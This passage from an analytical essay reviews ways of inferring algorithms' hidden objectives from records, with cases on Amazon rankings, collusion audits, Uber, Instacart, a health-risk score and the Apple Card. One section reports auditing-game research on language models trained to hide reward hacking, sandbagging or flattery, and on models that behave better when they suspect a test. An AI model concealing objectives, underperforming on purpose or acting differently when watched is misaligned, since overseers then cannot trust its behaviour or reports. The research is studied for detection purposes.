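Amazon made roughly this argument in reply. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon preferences its products over competitors' in search, new research finds*, the company denied favouring its brands in search and said it features items it thinks customers will want to buy. It also said the study "misrepresents the difference between search results and merchandising placements".

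That distinction has some basis. The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its Brands in Search Results* (2021) reported that Amazon's own and exclusive products made up 5.8 per cent of the products in its sample but took 19.5 per cent of the top positions. In most of those cases the page's source code contained the words "sponsored result", but shoppers saw only the label "featured from our brands". If Amazon does not count such placements as search results, its denial covers only part of what a shopper sees. Farronato and colleagues still found an advantage of 3.2 places after excluding products in special panels, but that exclusion would not remove promoted products in the ordinary list.

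Other studies of Amazon have reached different conclusions. Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023) found almost no evidence of self-preference when they measured visibility across the whole platform. Waldfogel's *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (2024) used more than 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites and found that Amazon's own products had an advantage of 24 places. That estimate adjusts only for basic product features, so part of the advantage probably reflects factors it leaves out.

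A change in the law provides better evidence. In September 2023 the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", which banned it from favouring its own products in rankings. Reimers and Waldfogel report that Amazon's brands then fell about 10 places, while their prices relative to other products did not change. Shoppers' tastes are unlikely to have changed at the same time, so Amazon probably chose to give its brands some of their earlier advantage. The fall doesn't show that the earlier ranking was wrong for customers, since, to avoid breaking the ban, Amazon may have ranked its products lower than they deserved.

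In a later study, *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), Farronato and colleagues tested whether shoppers would benefit if Amazon's own brands were removed or ranked lower. They used a browser extension to hide the brands from some shoppers, and built a model of demand from what people chose. They estimated that removing the brands would reduce consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay, by 5.5 per cent in the categories studied. Moving the brands down to the positions their recorded features justified would also reduce it slightly, because some shoppers particularly like these products.

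This supports Amazon's account, at least for the household goods, clothing and electronics in the study. That support depends on the demand model being right. The paper also discloses that Fradkin was about to join Amazon when the team submitted it, after completing the research. The studies give good evidence that Amazon's brands often rank higher than their recorded features would predict, but they do not establish that Amazon ranks them higher than customers would want, except perhaps among the discounted e-books.

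### Using price records to test for collusion

Sellers that use pricing algorithms may charge more than they would under competition, even if nobody told the algorithms to cooperate. Each seller could say that it was only trying to maximise its own profit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) presents a way to test that claim from records. A seller that is maximising its own profit charges the price that earns it the most, given its rivals' prices. A colluding seller keeps its price above that level, so it misses profitable sales.

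In one of their examples, rescaled here to dollars, each buyer values each of two sellers' products at a random amount between $0 and $100. The buyer chooses whichever is the better deal, or neither. Seller 1's cost is $10 and seller 2's is $20. Competition leads to prices of about $50 and $55, but the sellers could collude at $60 and $66. Seller 1 would then earn an average of $17.11 per buyer, up from $15.95 under competition. If seller 2 stayed at $66, however, seller 1 could earn $17.73 by cutting its price to $52. The 62-cent difference is seller 1's regret.

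Calibrated regret extends this idea to a seller that charges many different prices over $T$ rounds. It is the largest value that

$$R(\sigma, c) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t)) - (p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

can take. Here $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, $c$ is the seller's cost, and $x_t(p)$ is how much the seller would have sold in that round at price $p$. The symbol $\sigma$ stands for a rule that replaces each price with another, such as "charge $52 whenever you charged $60". In words, calibrated regret is the most that the seller could have gained per round by consistently replacing its prices in this way. As a good algorithm learns, its calibrated regret approaches zero.

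A simpler measure would compare the seller's profit with that of the best single price, but this can miss collusion. Suppose seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at less than $50. It charges them $30 and everyone else $66, the same as seller 2. No single price would earn it more, so the simpler measure shows no regret. Calibrated regret also considers replacing only the $66 price, and lowering that price to $60 would earn seller 1 more.

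The measure also allows for innocent correlations between sellers' prices. Hotels in a business district all charge more during the week because they know demand is higher, and each may still be charging its own best price. The auditor doesn't need to know what the sellers know, because any information they use shows up as a difference in their prices.

#### What the auditor needs

The difficulty is that records show sales only at the price the seller actually charged. Many pricing algorithms choose partly at random, however, and Hartline and colleagues require the seller to log the probability of each price as well as the price and the sales. The auditor can then estimate sales at any price by

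$$\tilde{x}_t(p) = \frac{D_t(p)\,x_t(p)}{\pi_t(p)}$$

where $D_t(p)$ is 1 if the seller charged $p$ in round $t$ and 0 if it did not, and $\pi_t(p)$ is the probability of charging $p$ in that round. Suppose seller 1's algorithm charges $52 with a probability of 5 per cent. Over 1,000 rounds, about 50 buyers see that price, and 21 of them buy. Each sale counts as 1/0.05, or 20, giving an estimate of 420 sales per 1,000 buyers. The auditor can now compare $52 with $60 without submitting any queries, because the algorithm has already run the experiment.

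The auditor may not know the seller's cost either. Hartline and colleagues ask the regulator for a range of possible costs and use whichever cost in the range gives the seller the lowest regret. This favors the seller, so a colluding seller can pass. In the example, $60 would be seller 1's best price if its cost were about $26. A regulator who knew that the cost was between $5 and $15 could tell that the price was too high, but one who allowed for costs up to $30 could not.

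The seller passes if its estimated regret, plus a margin of error, is no more than twice a target level. Hartline and colleagues proved that the number of rounds needed for a reliable answer is at most

$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar{p}}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\min}}+1\right)^2$$

where $k$ is the number of possible prices, $\bar{p}$ is the highest of them, $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of error, $\varepsilon$ is the precision required, and $\pi_{\min}$ is the lowest probability that the algorithm ever gives to any price. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of rounds, and halving $\pi_{\min}$ nearly does.

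With 10 prices, a 5 per cent chance of error, a precision of 5 per cent of the highest price, and a minimum probability of 0.5 per cent, the formula gives about 27 billion rounds. A seller with a million buyers a day would need 73 years of records. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a real audit might need far fewer rounds, but the result does not show that the test is practical for an ordinary shop.

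An algorithm that rarely experiments can meet the minimum by choosing a price completely at random in a small share of rounds. In the example, that share would be 5 per cent, which would add at most 5 per cent of the highest price to the seller's regret.

Hartline and colleagues prefer records to test queries because a seller could design its algorithm to behave well when tested, as Volkswagen did for emissions tests. Cen and Alur's argument that an audit needs query access is weaker here, since the log already contains random variation that the auditor would otherwise have to introduce.

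#### Why passing is not proof of innocence

Requiring every price to have some chance of appearing excludes many honest sellers. A shop may always charge $2.99 and never $3.00, or may have good reasons to avoid some prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) dropped this requirement in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. For prices the seller never used, they assume whatever sales would make the seller's regret highest without contradicting the records. They call the result pessimistic calibrated regret.

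If sales never increase when the price rises, as the 2024 paper assumes, the shop could not have sold more at $3.00 than at $2.99. It therefore missed at most a cent per sale and can still pass. A seller that had tried only $40 and $60 would have more trouble passing, because its records would not rule out that $52 was much more profitable. The new audit passes at least as many sellers as any other audit that reliably fails those with lasting calibrated regret. If the algorithm changes slowly, the audit can also use the pattern of recent prices in place of exact probabilities.

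The 2025 paper suggests that the audit could serve as a per se rule, which in US antitrust law bans a practice without any inquiry into its effects. It argues that every firm could comply, because good pricing algorithms either pass already or need only small changes. The law could therefore treat failing the audit as an offence without proof that the seller had colluded. Some sellers would fail only because their algorithms set prices badly.

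Passing the audit does not prove a seller's innocence either, since a seller can pass by behaving as if its costs were higher than they are. Hartline and colleagues showed that this can happen without deliberate deception. They simulated sellers using Q-learning, a common learning method, which settled on prices above the competitive level. The sellers' measured regret was high when the regulator had a narrow and accurate range for their costs, but low when the range extended far above the true cost. Hartline and colleagues suggest that a regulator should then investigate which costs are reasonable in that market. The audit also covers only one run of the algorithm, so the same software could pass in one market and fail in another.

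A failed audit shows that the seller's own immediate profit does not explain its prices, given the range of costs, but it does not show whether the explanation is collusion, incompetence or some other aim, such as keeping prices stable to please customers.

### Uber's cut of the fare

Other studies have examined how platforms divide money between themselves, their customers and their workers. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) obtained Uber's records through drivers, who have a legal right in the UK to a copy of their personal data. The records covered 258 drivers and more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Because they came from Uber's own systems, they included passengers' fares, which the app had stopped showing to drivers.

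Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare, first 20 per cent and later 25 per cent. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, under which Uber sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. When reports appeared that Uber was taking much larger shares, a spokesman said that its share had been stable for many years.

Uber's average share per trip was still 25 per cent, but the median had risen to 29 per cent, and Uber took more than half the fare on some trips while losing money on others. Binns and colleagues also found that Uber took a larger share of higher fares. The average per trip therefore understates Uber's share of total fares, because it counts a cheap trip as much as an expensive one. If Uber takes 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, its average share is 25 per cent, yet it keeps £17 out of £50, or 34 per cent. The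 amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, rose 38 per cent, from £8.47 in the two years to February 2022 to £11.70 after the change.

They also trained models to predict drivers' pay from more than 60 facts about each trip, such as its distance and the time of day. A model trained on 2021 data explained 84 per cent of the variation in pay in 2022. One trained on 2022 data did worse in 2023 than guessing the average. A model trained on 2023 data explained 89 per cent of the variation in 2024, so the new pay was not random, and Uber seemed to have replaced one fairly regular system with another.

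The records show that Uber's share now depends on the fare, which a passenger or driver could not have learned from the average share, but they do not show why. Uber might be charging more to passengers who are willing to pay more, or using profitable trips to subsidise cheap ones and keep drivers available. The data also cannot easily show whether Uber pays individual drivers according to how little they will accept, because each trip appears only in the records of the driver who took it, and those records do not include what Uber would have offered another driver.

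The effect on drivers' pay is less certain than the change in Uber's share. Of 114 drivers with records for the year before and the year after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards, allowing for waiting time. Binns and colleagues say they cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay because passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed. The drivers had volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for gig workers, so they may have had more problems with Uber than most drivers. Uber also subtracts passenger discounts and some fees when it calculates its share, but the researchers did not.

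### Instacart's price tests

The main problem in the Uber study was that no two drivers were offered the same trip. Three US organisations avoided a similar problem in a study of the grocery service Instacart by asking volunteers to shop for the same items at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) describes five tests in September 2025 in which volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from a particular shop to their baskets and took screenshots of the prices. Of the 437 people who submitted data, 193 had screenshots that were complete and correct enough to use.

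About 74 per cent of the items had more than one price, and some had five. A dozen eggs at one Washington supermarket cost between $3.99 and $4.79. The total for the same basket varied by about 7 per cent on average. Because everyone shopped from the same store at the same time, differences in cost, stock or demand could not explain the variation.

Groundwork Collaborative and its partners then compared prices by shoppers' age, race, sex, income and, in some tests, previous use of Instacart. The differences between groups were small and not statistically significant. Instacart said that it assigned customers to price tests at random and used no personal or demographic data, although brands that advertise on the service could use data about shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts.

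The results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. With only 193 people across five tests, the study could easily have missed a modest link between income and price. The researchers also couldn't test for traits they hadn't recorded, such as what people had bought elsewhere. The tests showed that Instacart charged people different prices for the same groceries, but found no evidence that it set prices according to who those people were.

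The records could not have revealed the purpose of random prices, because under random assignment the residual does not correlate with any other variable. The purpose is known because Instacart disclosed it to retailers, though not to shoppers. The company advertised its pricing software as a way to increase sales and profit margins through automated experiments, and said that shoppers would not know they were taking part. According to Fortune (2025), the programme was meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay.

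Instacart ended the tests on 22 December 2025. BGR's *Instacart Ends AI Price Experiment After Consumer Reports Investigation* quotes the company's promise that families buying the same items from the same store at the same time would now see the same prices. This protects shoppers from being charged more at random, but the collusion audit relies on random prices. To pass such an audit, a seller that made the same promise would have to vary its prices from one hour or day to the next, and could no longer compare two customers at the same moment.

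## Laboratory tests in which the objective is known

In most field studies, nobody outside the firm knows the true objective. Outsiders know the purpose of Instacart's random prices only because the company told its retailers. When two methods disagree, as they did about Spotify, researchers have no known answer to check them against and cannot calculate how often either method succeeds.

Researchers can avoid this problem by building a hidden objective into a system and asking someone else to find it. The simulations of police officers and lenders did something similar, but their decision-makers followed simple rules. More recent tests use language models and game-playing programs, whose behaviour is much more varied, and the investigators aren't told the objective.

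### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden objective or habit, and another group tries to identify it. Samuel Marks and colleagues describe an early game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden objective was reward hacking, which means getting high marks from whatever grades the model without doing what the graders wanted, and they trained the model to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in that game found the objective.

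That is encouraging, but four teams give only a rough idea of the success rate. If each team had a 50 per cent chance, three or more would succeed 31 per cent of the time. Investigators did worse in a 2025 game about sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly on tests of its abilities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used that game to evaluate ten detection methods. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, investigators who could only query the models could not identify the ones that were sandbagging.

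Human teams are also expensive, and a team that has learned the answer cannot repeat the test. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and gave it 56 models to audit. They started with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and inventing citations. They implanted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to disclose it, which made four models per behaviour. The agent questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

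The agent could always chat with the model. The table shows how often it succeeded with various extra tools.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI model that wrote varied texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI model that wrote varied openings for the audited model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
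| Changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

These rates overstate how well the agent would do in a real audit, where an auditor who made ten accusations and got nine wrong would soon lose credibility. All 56 models also had something hidden in them, so the test cannot measure how often the agent would wrongly accuse a model with nothing hidden.

The transcripts are the closest thing in this study to decision records, and they slightly reduced the overall success rate. They helped with some behaviours. On models that gave in to users who were wrong, the agent succeeded in 41 of 64 attempts with the transcripts and 17 without them. But on models that withheld information to protect animals, it succeeded in only 37 of 64 attempts with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them. The transcripts came from a fairly narrow set of scenarios, many of them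 about sabotage. After reading the summaries, the agent asked the model far fewer questions of its own, and it often used them to pursue ideas from the transcripts that turned out to be irrelevant. An auditor whose records cover the wrong situations could be misled in the same way.

Even good evidence did not always lead to the right hypothesis. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The transcript summaries described this directly, but the agent interpreted it as an attempt to please the user and missed the hidden behaviour. Lending researchers mostly avoid this problem because they start with a suspicion, such as racial bias, and test for it, whereas an auditor looking for any hidden objective must first think of the right one.

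Some behaviours appear only in particular circumstances. One group of models gave nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic, the AI company, and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because this produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim itself, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor could find it in a log of ordinary use only if some users had said where they worked and the auditor thought to compare them with the rest.

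Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with the easiest group and 22.2 per cent with the hardest. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to admit to it. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group better resembles a commercial model that has picked up a hidden objective by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be easier to audit than such a model, because narrow training leaves clearer traces inside a model.

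### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

The agent in these tests could always question the model. To find out how much an investigator loses by only observing, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, asked language models to reconstruct 75 hidden game-playing programs from how those programs played. The programs covered five games, including poker and a snake game, and the longest had more than 400 lines of code.

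In each of five rounds, an investigating model received logs of the hidden program playing against 20 opponents and wrote a program meant to make the same moves. In the version with experiments, it could also design up to five opponents per round and see how the hidden program responded. For example, GPT-5 wrote a snake that avoided walls, so that games would last longer and the hidden program would face more varied situations.

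Rahmani and colleagues measured the difference between the two programs' moves on new games:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d(\hat a_t, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the hidden program's move at step $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the reconstruction's move in the same situation, and $d$ runs from 0 for identical moves to 1 for completely different ones. For example, if the hidden program bets 100 chips in poker, betting 90 is a small error and folding is a large one. Each investigator began with a simple working program. If that program's distance from the hidden program was 0.40 and the best reconstruction's was 0.10, the investigator had closed 75 per cent of the gap to an exact match. When the twelve models in the main comparison were allowed to run experiments, each model's average was between 34 and 72 per cent of the gap closed.

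Four of them also did the task without experiments. The table shows the average remaining distance, so lower is better. Programs picked from the pool without any learning averaged 0.35.

| Investigator | Watching only | Watching and experiments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Experiments reduced DeepSeek's remaining error by about a fifth and GPT-5's by about 8 per cent, but made no difference on average for the other two models. GPT-5's gain is small enough to be chance, since each model attempted each program only once and results in three of the games varied a lot between attempts. Part of DeepSeek's gain may also be chance. Its poker distances without experiments averaged 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.24, about what would result if one of 15 reconstructions had failed completely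 and the rest had been as good as those made with experiments.

The weaker models often wasted their experiments. GPT-5.4-mini, for instance, tended to submit opponents that did nothing. Skill seems to have mattered more here than access to experiments, since making a newer model, GPT-5.5, reason for longer reduced its distance from 0.12 to 0.08 with the same access.

This difference is the nearest available measure of what an auditor loses by having only records, and it is surprisingly small. I would expect the loss to be larger in lending, for three reasons. The game logs recorded the situations in which the hidden program acted, but the public mortgage file leaves out credit scores. The investigators also saw the program face opponents drawn from a pool of 39 other programs, which gave them much of the variety they would otherwise have had to create by experiment. Finally, they could not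 put the program in a situation of their choosing, only design an opponent that might lead it there, whereas a housing group with query access could change only the district on an application.

The scoring also favoured watching, because Rahmani and colleagues tested the reconstructions on games against the same kind of opponents that had appeared in the logs. Misunderstanding rare situations therefore barely lowered an investigator's score, but an undisclosed objective might matter only in such situations, as with the models that praised Anthropic's researchers.

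Investigators did better with detailed logs than with written summaries of the hidden program's behaviour. With summaries, GPT-5's average distance rose only slightly, to 0.17, but GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 0.23 to 0.35. In a separate tournament, models that had a reconstruction of their opponent's program won more often than models that knew only the rules, but less often than models that had the real program.

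A reconstructed program is a decision rule, not an objective. GPT-5 worked out that one snake avoided unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food and moved vertically when two routes were equally short. This rule predicts the snake's moves, but its purpose is obvious only because everyone knows what the game rewards. A reconstructed lending rule that rejected people in the east would not show why the lender wanted to avoid them. It might not even be the lender's real rule, because different programs can behave almost identically, as Rahmani and colleagues point out.

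### Recovering the cost of a mistake

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to recover something closer to an objective. They asked language models to diagnose patients from descriptions, in cases covering heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying infants. They wanted to measure how much more weight each model gave to missing an illness (a false negative) than to diagnosing one that was absent (a false positive).

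For each patient, they first asked the model for the probability $p$ that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation they asked for a decision, which could be that the patient was ill, that the patient was well, or that the model would rather defer. If the costs of a false positive, a false negative and a deferral are $c_{FP}$, $c_{FN}$ and $c_D$, the expected cost of each choice is

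$$\ell_{\text{ill}} = (1-p)\,c_{FP}, \qquad \ell_{\text{well}} = p\,c_{FN}, \qquad \ell_{\text{defer}} = c_D.$$

A perfectly consistent model would always pick the cheapest. Yamin and colleagues allowed for some randomness by using a logit model, in which cheaper choices are more likely but not certain:

$$P(\text{choice } a) = \frac{e^{-\ell_a}}{e^{-\ell_{\text{ill}}}+e^{-\ell_{\text{well}}}+e^{-\ell_{\text{defer}}}}$$

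Suppose a false positive costs 2, a false negative costs 6 and a deferral costs 1, and the model puts a patient's chance of illness at 0.3. The expected costs are 1.4 for "ill", 1.8 for "well" and 1 for deferring, so the formula gives these choices probabilities of 32, 21 and 47 per cent respectively. The researchers worked backwards from the beliefs and choices, using a computer to search for the three costs that made those choices most likely.

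The data determine only the ratios between the costs, because doubling both the costs and the noise in the model's choices would leave its behavior unchanged. Yamin and colleagues therefore fixed the amount of noise and reported the other costs relative to that of a false positive. In the example, a false negative is three times as costly as a false positive.

#### How well the estimates fitted

They then checked how often each model's decision had the lowest expected cost, given its stated belief and the fitted costs. For comparison, they repeated the check with the costs each model said it would use. The last column shows the fit to a further set of decisions, for which the prompt included the true probability of illness.

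| Model | Fitted costs | Costs the model reported | Fitted costs, with true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 74.6% | 58.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 Minimal | 82.2% | 24.2% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 90.6% |

"High" and "Minimal" refer to how much GPT-5 reasoned before answering. For every model, the fitted costs described the decisions better than the model's own account did. The comparison slightly favors the fitted costs, because the researchers fitted them to these same decisions. But that advantage can't easily explain a gap as wide as GPT-5 Minimal's, and the gap suggests that an auditor should not rely on asking a model for its objective.

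Because nobody had implanted an objective, the score measures only how well a set of costs summarises the decisions, not whether the method found the true objective. In some settings the models deferred almost every time. A very low cost of deferral would fit nearly all of those decisions and reveal little about how the model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm.

Yamin and colleagues came closer to testing a known objective when they told the models which costs to use. The estimated ratios usually moved towards the instructed ones, but they often stopped short or went too far, and for GPT-5 High they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5 per cent of comparisons. This is one way an undisclosed objective could arise by accident. A hospital could write its priorities into the prompt and publish them in good faith, and the system could still follow different ones.

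Giving a model the probability of illness also seemed to change its aims. It deferred less, as if it now assigned a higher penalty to deferring, although the new information was only about the patient. This is a problem for methods that separate a decision-maker's beliefs from its aims by observing it under different conditions, because they assume that the aims stay the same when the information changes.

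#### Why the method needs beliefs

Suppose that a model never defers and diagnoses illness whenever a patient's actual risk is at least 0.25. If the model correctly estimates the risk at that threshold as 0.25, its objective must weight a false negative three times as heavily as a false positive, because the expected losses from the two mistakes are equal there. If it estimates the risk as 0.50, its objective must weight them equally. An auditor who has only the patients' details and the diagnoses cannot tell which is the case. The same problem arises with the lender whose model doubles everybody's risk.

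Yamin and colleagues could ask a model for its probabilities, and they also tested whether errors in the answers would matter. Random errors that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10 per cent changed the typical cost ratio by no more than 2.5 per cent, and averaging five answers per patient changed it by less than 2 per cent. These checks suggest that random errors have little effect, but they would not detect a model that consistently reported half the risk it acted on.

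A decision log seldom contains anything equivalent to these beliefs. A conventional credit model calculates a risk score, which the lender could record. A language model may output "deny" for an application without ever outputting a probability, so the auditor would have to prompt it for one. That requires query access to the same version of the model, which the operator may have since replaced.

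### Models that suspect a test

Questioning a model has its own drawback, because the model may recognise the test and behave differently. OpenAI states that such awareness has already influenced the results of tests that judge models by their behaviour.

Evaluation awareness also seems to be increasing. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude models during automated audits, looking for cases in which a model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a significant choice. It found such cases in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic said little about how the choices changed, so readers cannot tell whether the audits made the model look better or worse than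 it is.

An experiment on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggests that a model can look better in a test because it suspects it is being tested. Researchers suppressed some of the internal features that were active when the model regarded a situation as fake or suspicious. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI. This is what one would expect if the model had been behaving well partly because it thought someone was checking, though suppressing those features could also have had other effects.

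Records from real use have an advantage over laboratory tests because the model was deciding on real applicants and had less evidence that it was being tested. Conventional credit models don't detect tests on their own, though a developer could program one to recognise an auditor's queries. With either kind of model, decisions that the operator logged before anyone announced an audit would be hard to tailor to that audit.

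The protection is incomplete because a model that assumed someone would eventually read its logs could behave well all the time, or pursue its objective in ways that a reader would miss. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. These monitors are often other AI models, which review a system's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. That text may therefore become less useful to an auditor looking for a model's beliefs.

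OpenAI has combined real records with queries by taking recent conversations with an existing model, deleting the model's replies and having a new model write replacements. OpenAI searches the new replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimates how common each will be, then checks the estimates against real conversations after release. In its paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI argues that using real conversations avoids most of the cues by which a model could recognise a test. The housing group could similarly run a lender's past applications through the lender's model, changing only the district in each, but the lender would have to provide the complete applications and access to the model.

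## Field cases in which the inferred objective could be checked

Operators rarely give outsiders that much access. Sometimes, however, outsiders infer what a deployed system is doing from limited evidence, and documents or fuller data later help show whether they were right. This has happened with a health-care algorithm, a credit card, an insurer's pricing plan and a police risk score.

### A health score that predicted cost

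US hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined whether one of these algorithms worked equally well for Black and white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used insurance claims, but not race, to give each patient a yearly risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

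The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. These included the scores as well as later medical costs, diagnoses and test results. With the scores they could compare patients whom the algorithm had rated equally, which avoids the problem of infra-marginality in an ordinary outcome test. If a score $R$ predicts some quantity $Y$ accurately for both groups, then

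$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

Black and white patients with the same score should have the same average $Y$. An auditor who doesn't know the target can try several candidates for $Y$, as with outcome tests.

| Patients compared | Measure | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the 97th percentile of scores | Chronic conditions | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| At the median score | Annual medical cost | $5,147 | $4,995 |
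| In the top 5% of scores | Annual medical cost | $35,541 | $34,059 |

Cost comes close to satisfying the equation, but health does not. The two differ because the health system spends less on Black patients, on average $1,801 a year less than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore give Black patients lower scores, on average, than equally sick white patients.

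Obermeyer and colleagues could also see that the developers had trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending, so they did not have to rely on this inference. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. Training the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

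Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients the hospital automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

This is the clearest case in which records revealed a system's target, but the decisions alone were not enough. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled in the programme but only 11.9 per cent of all patients in the study. Someone who saw only the enrolments might have concluded that the programme favoured Black patients.

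Even with scores and outcomes, an auditor might not have been able to identify the exact target. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own and examined the patients each model scored above the 97th percentile. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of this group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 per cent when it predicted avoidable cost, such as emergency visits, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions. The original algorithm's figure was 17.7 per cent, about midway between those of the two cost models. The group's racial make-up is therefore evidence against health as the target, but an auditor could not have used it to determine which kind of cost the algorithm predicted.

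Optum, the company behind the algorithm, did not dispute that its target was cost. In a statement quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, it welcomed the finding that its "cost model" predicted cost well. But it called the conclusions misleading, because it intended hospitals to combine the score with other information, especially the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Doctors did have a say in enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from among those with similar scores.

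The developers predicted cost because insurance claims record it well, and hospitals used the result as a measure of need, so nobody seems to have concealed the objective. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, call such a mismatch label bias and consider it present in virtually all real uses of such algorithms. If they are right, an auditor without a specific suspicion could start by asking which easily recorded quantity the developers might have used in place of the one they cared about.

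### The Apple Card and credit limits for women

In November 2019, three months after Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's and that they had no separate accounts or assets, according to PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner*. Other customers accused the bank of giving women lower limits or unfairly rejecting them. A customer-service agent could not explain the difference to the entrepreneur. Within days, the bank raised both wives' limits to match their husbands', which may have looked like an admission.

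Spouses have separate credit histories, so they may not be a matched pair even if they share a home, an income and savings. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) explains that the spouses who complained typically had different credit scores. In some couples only one spouse's name was on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had one.

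People also choose which pairs to report. Suppose that 50,000 couples apply, and that in 1 per cent of them one spouse gets ten times the other's limit. The higher limit goes to the husband in 250 of these 500 couples and to the wife in the rest. If only the couples in which the wife got less complain, the public will see what looks like overwhelming evidence of bias against women, even though the system is unbiased.

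The Department had much better evidence than the public. It reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and ran a regression on the bank's data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and it found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. The bank could also explain its decision on every complaint, citing factors such as income, debt and missed payments. But the Department criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency.

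This is good evidence against the original accusation, but outsiders cannot check the regression because the Department did not publish the list of controls or the size of the gap between men and women, before or after adjustment. Controlling for credit history could also cause included-variable bias. A woman who has helped pay a mortgage in her husband's name, for example, may be a better risk than her credit record suggests. To test for this, an auditor would need repayment data, and the card was only three months old when the complaints began. The Department warned that credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination even when lenders use them lawfully.

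### Allstate's proposed prices

Most US states forbid car insurers from charging prices that do not reflect risk. Consumer advocates suspected that some insurers were estimating how much each customer would pay before switching to a competitor, a practice called price optimisation. In 2014 the Consumer Federation of America accused Allstate of doing this.

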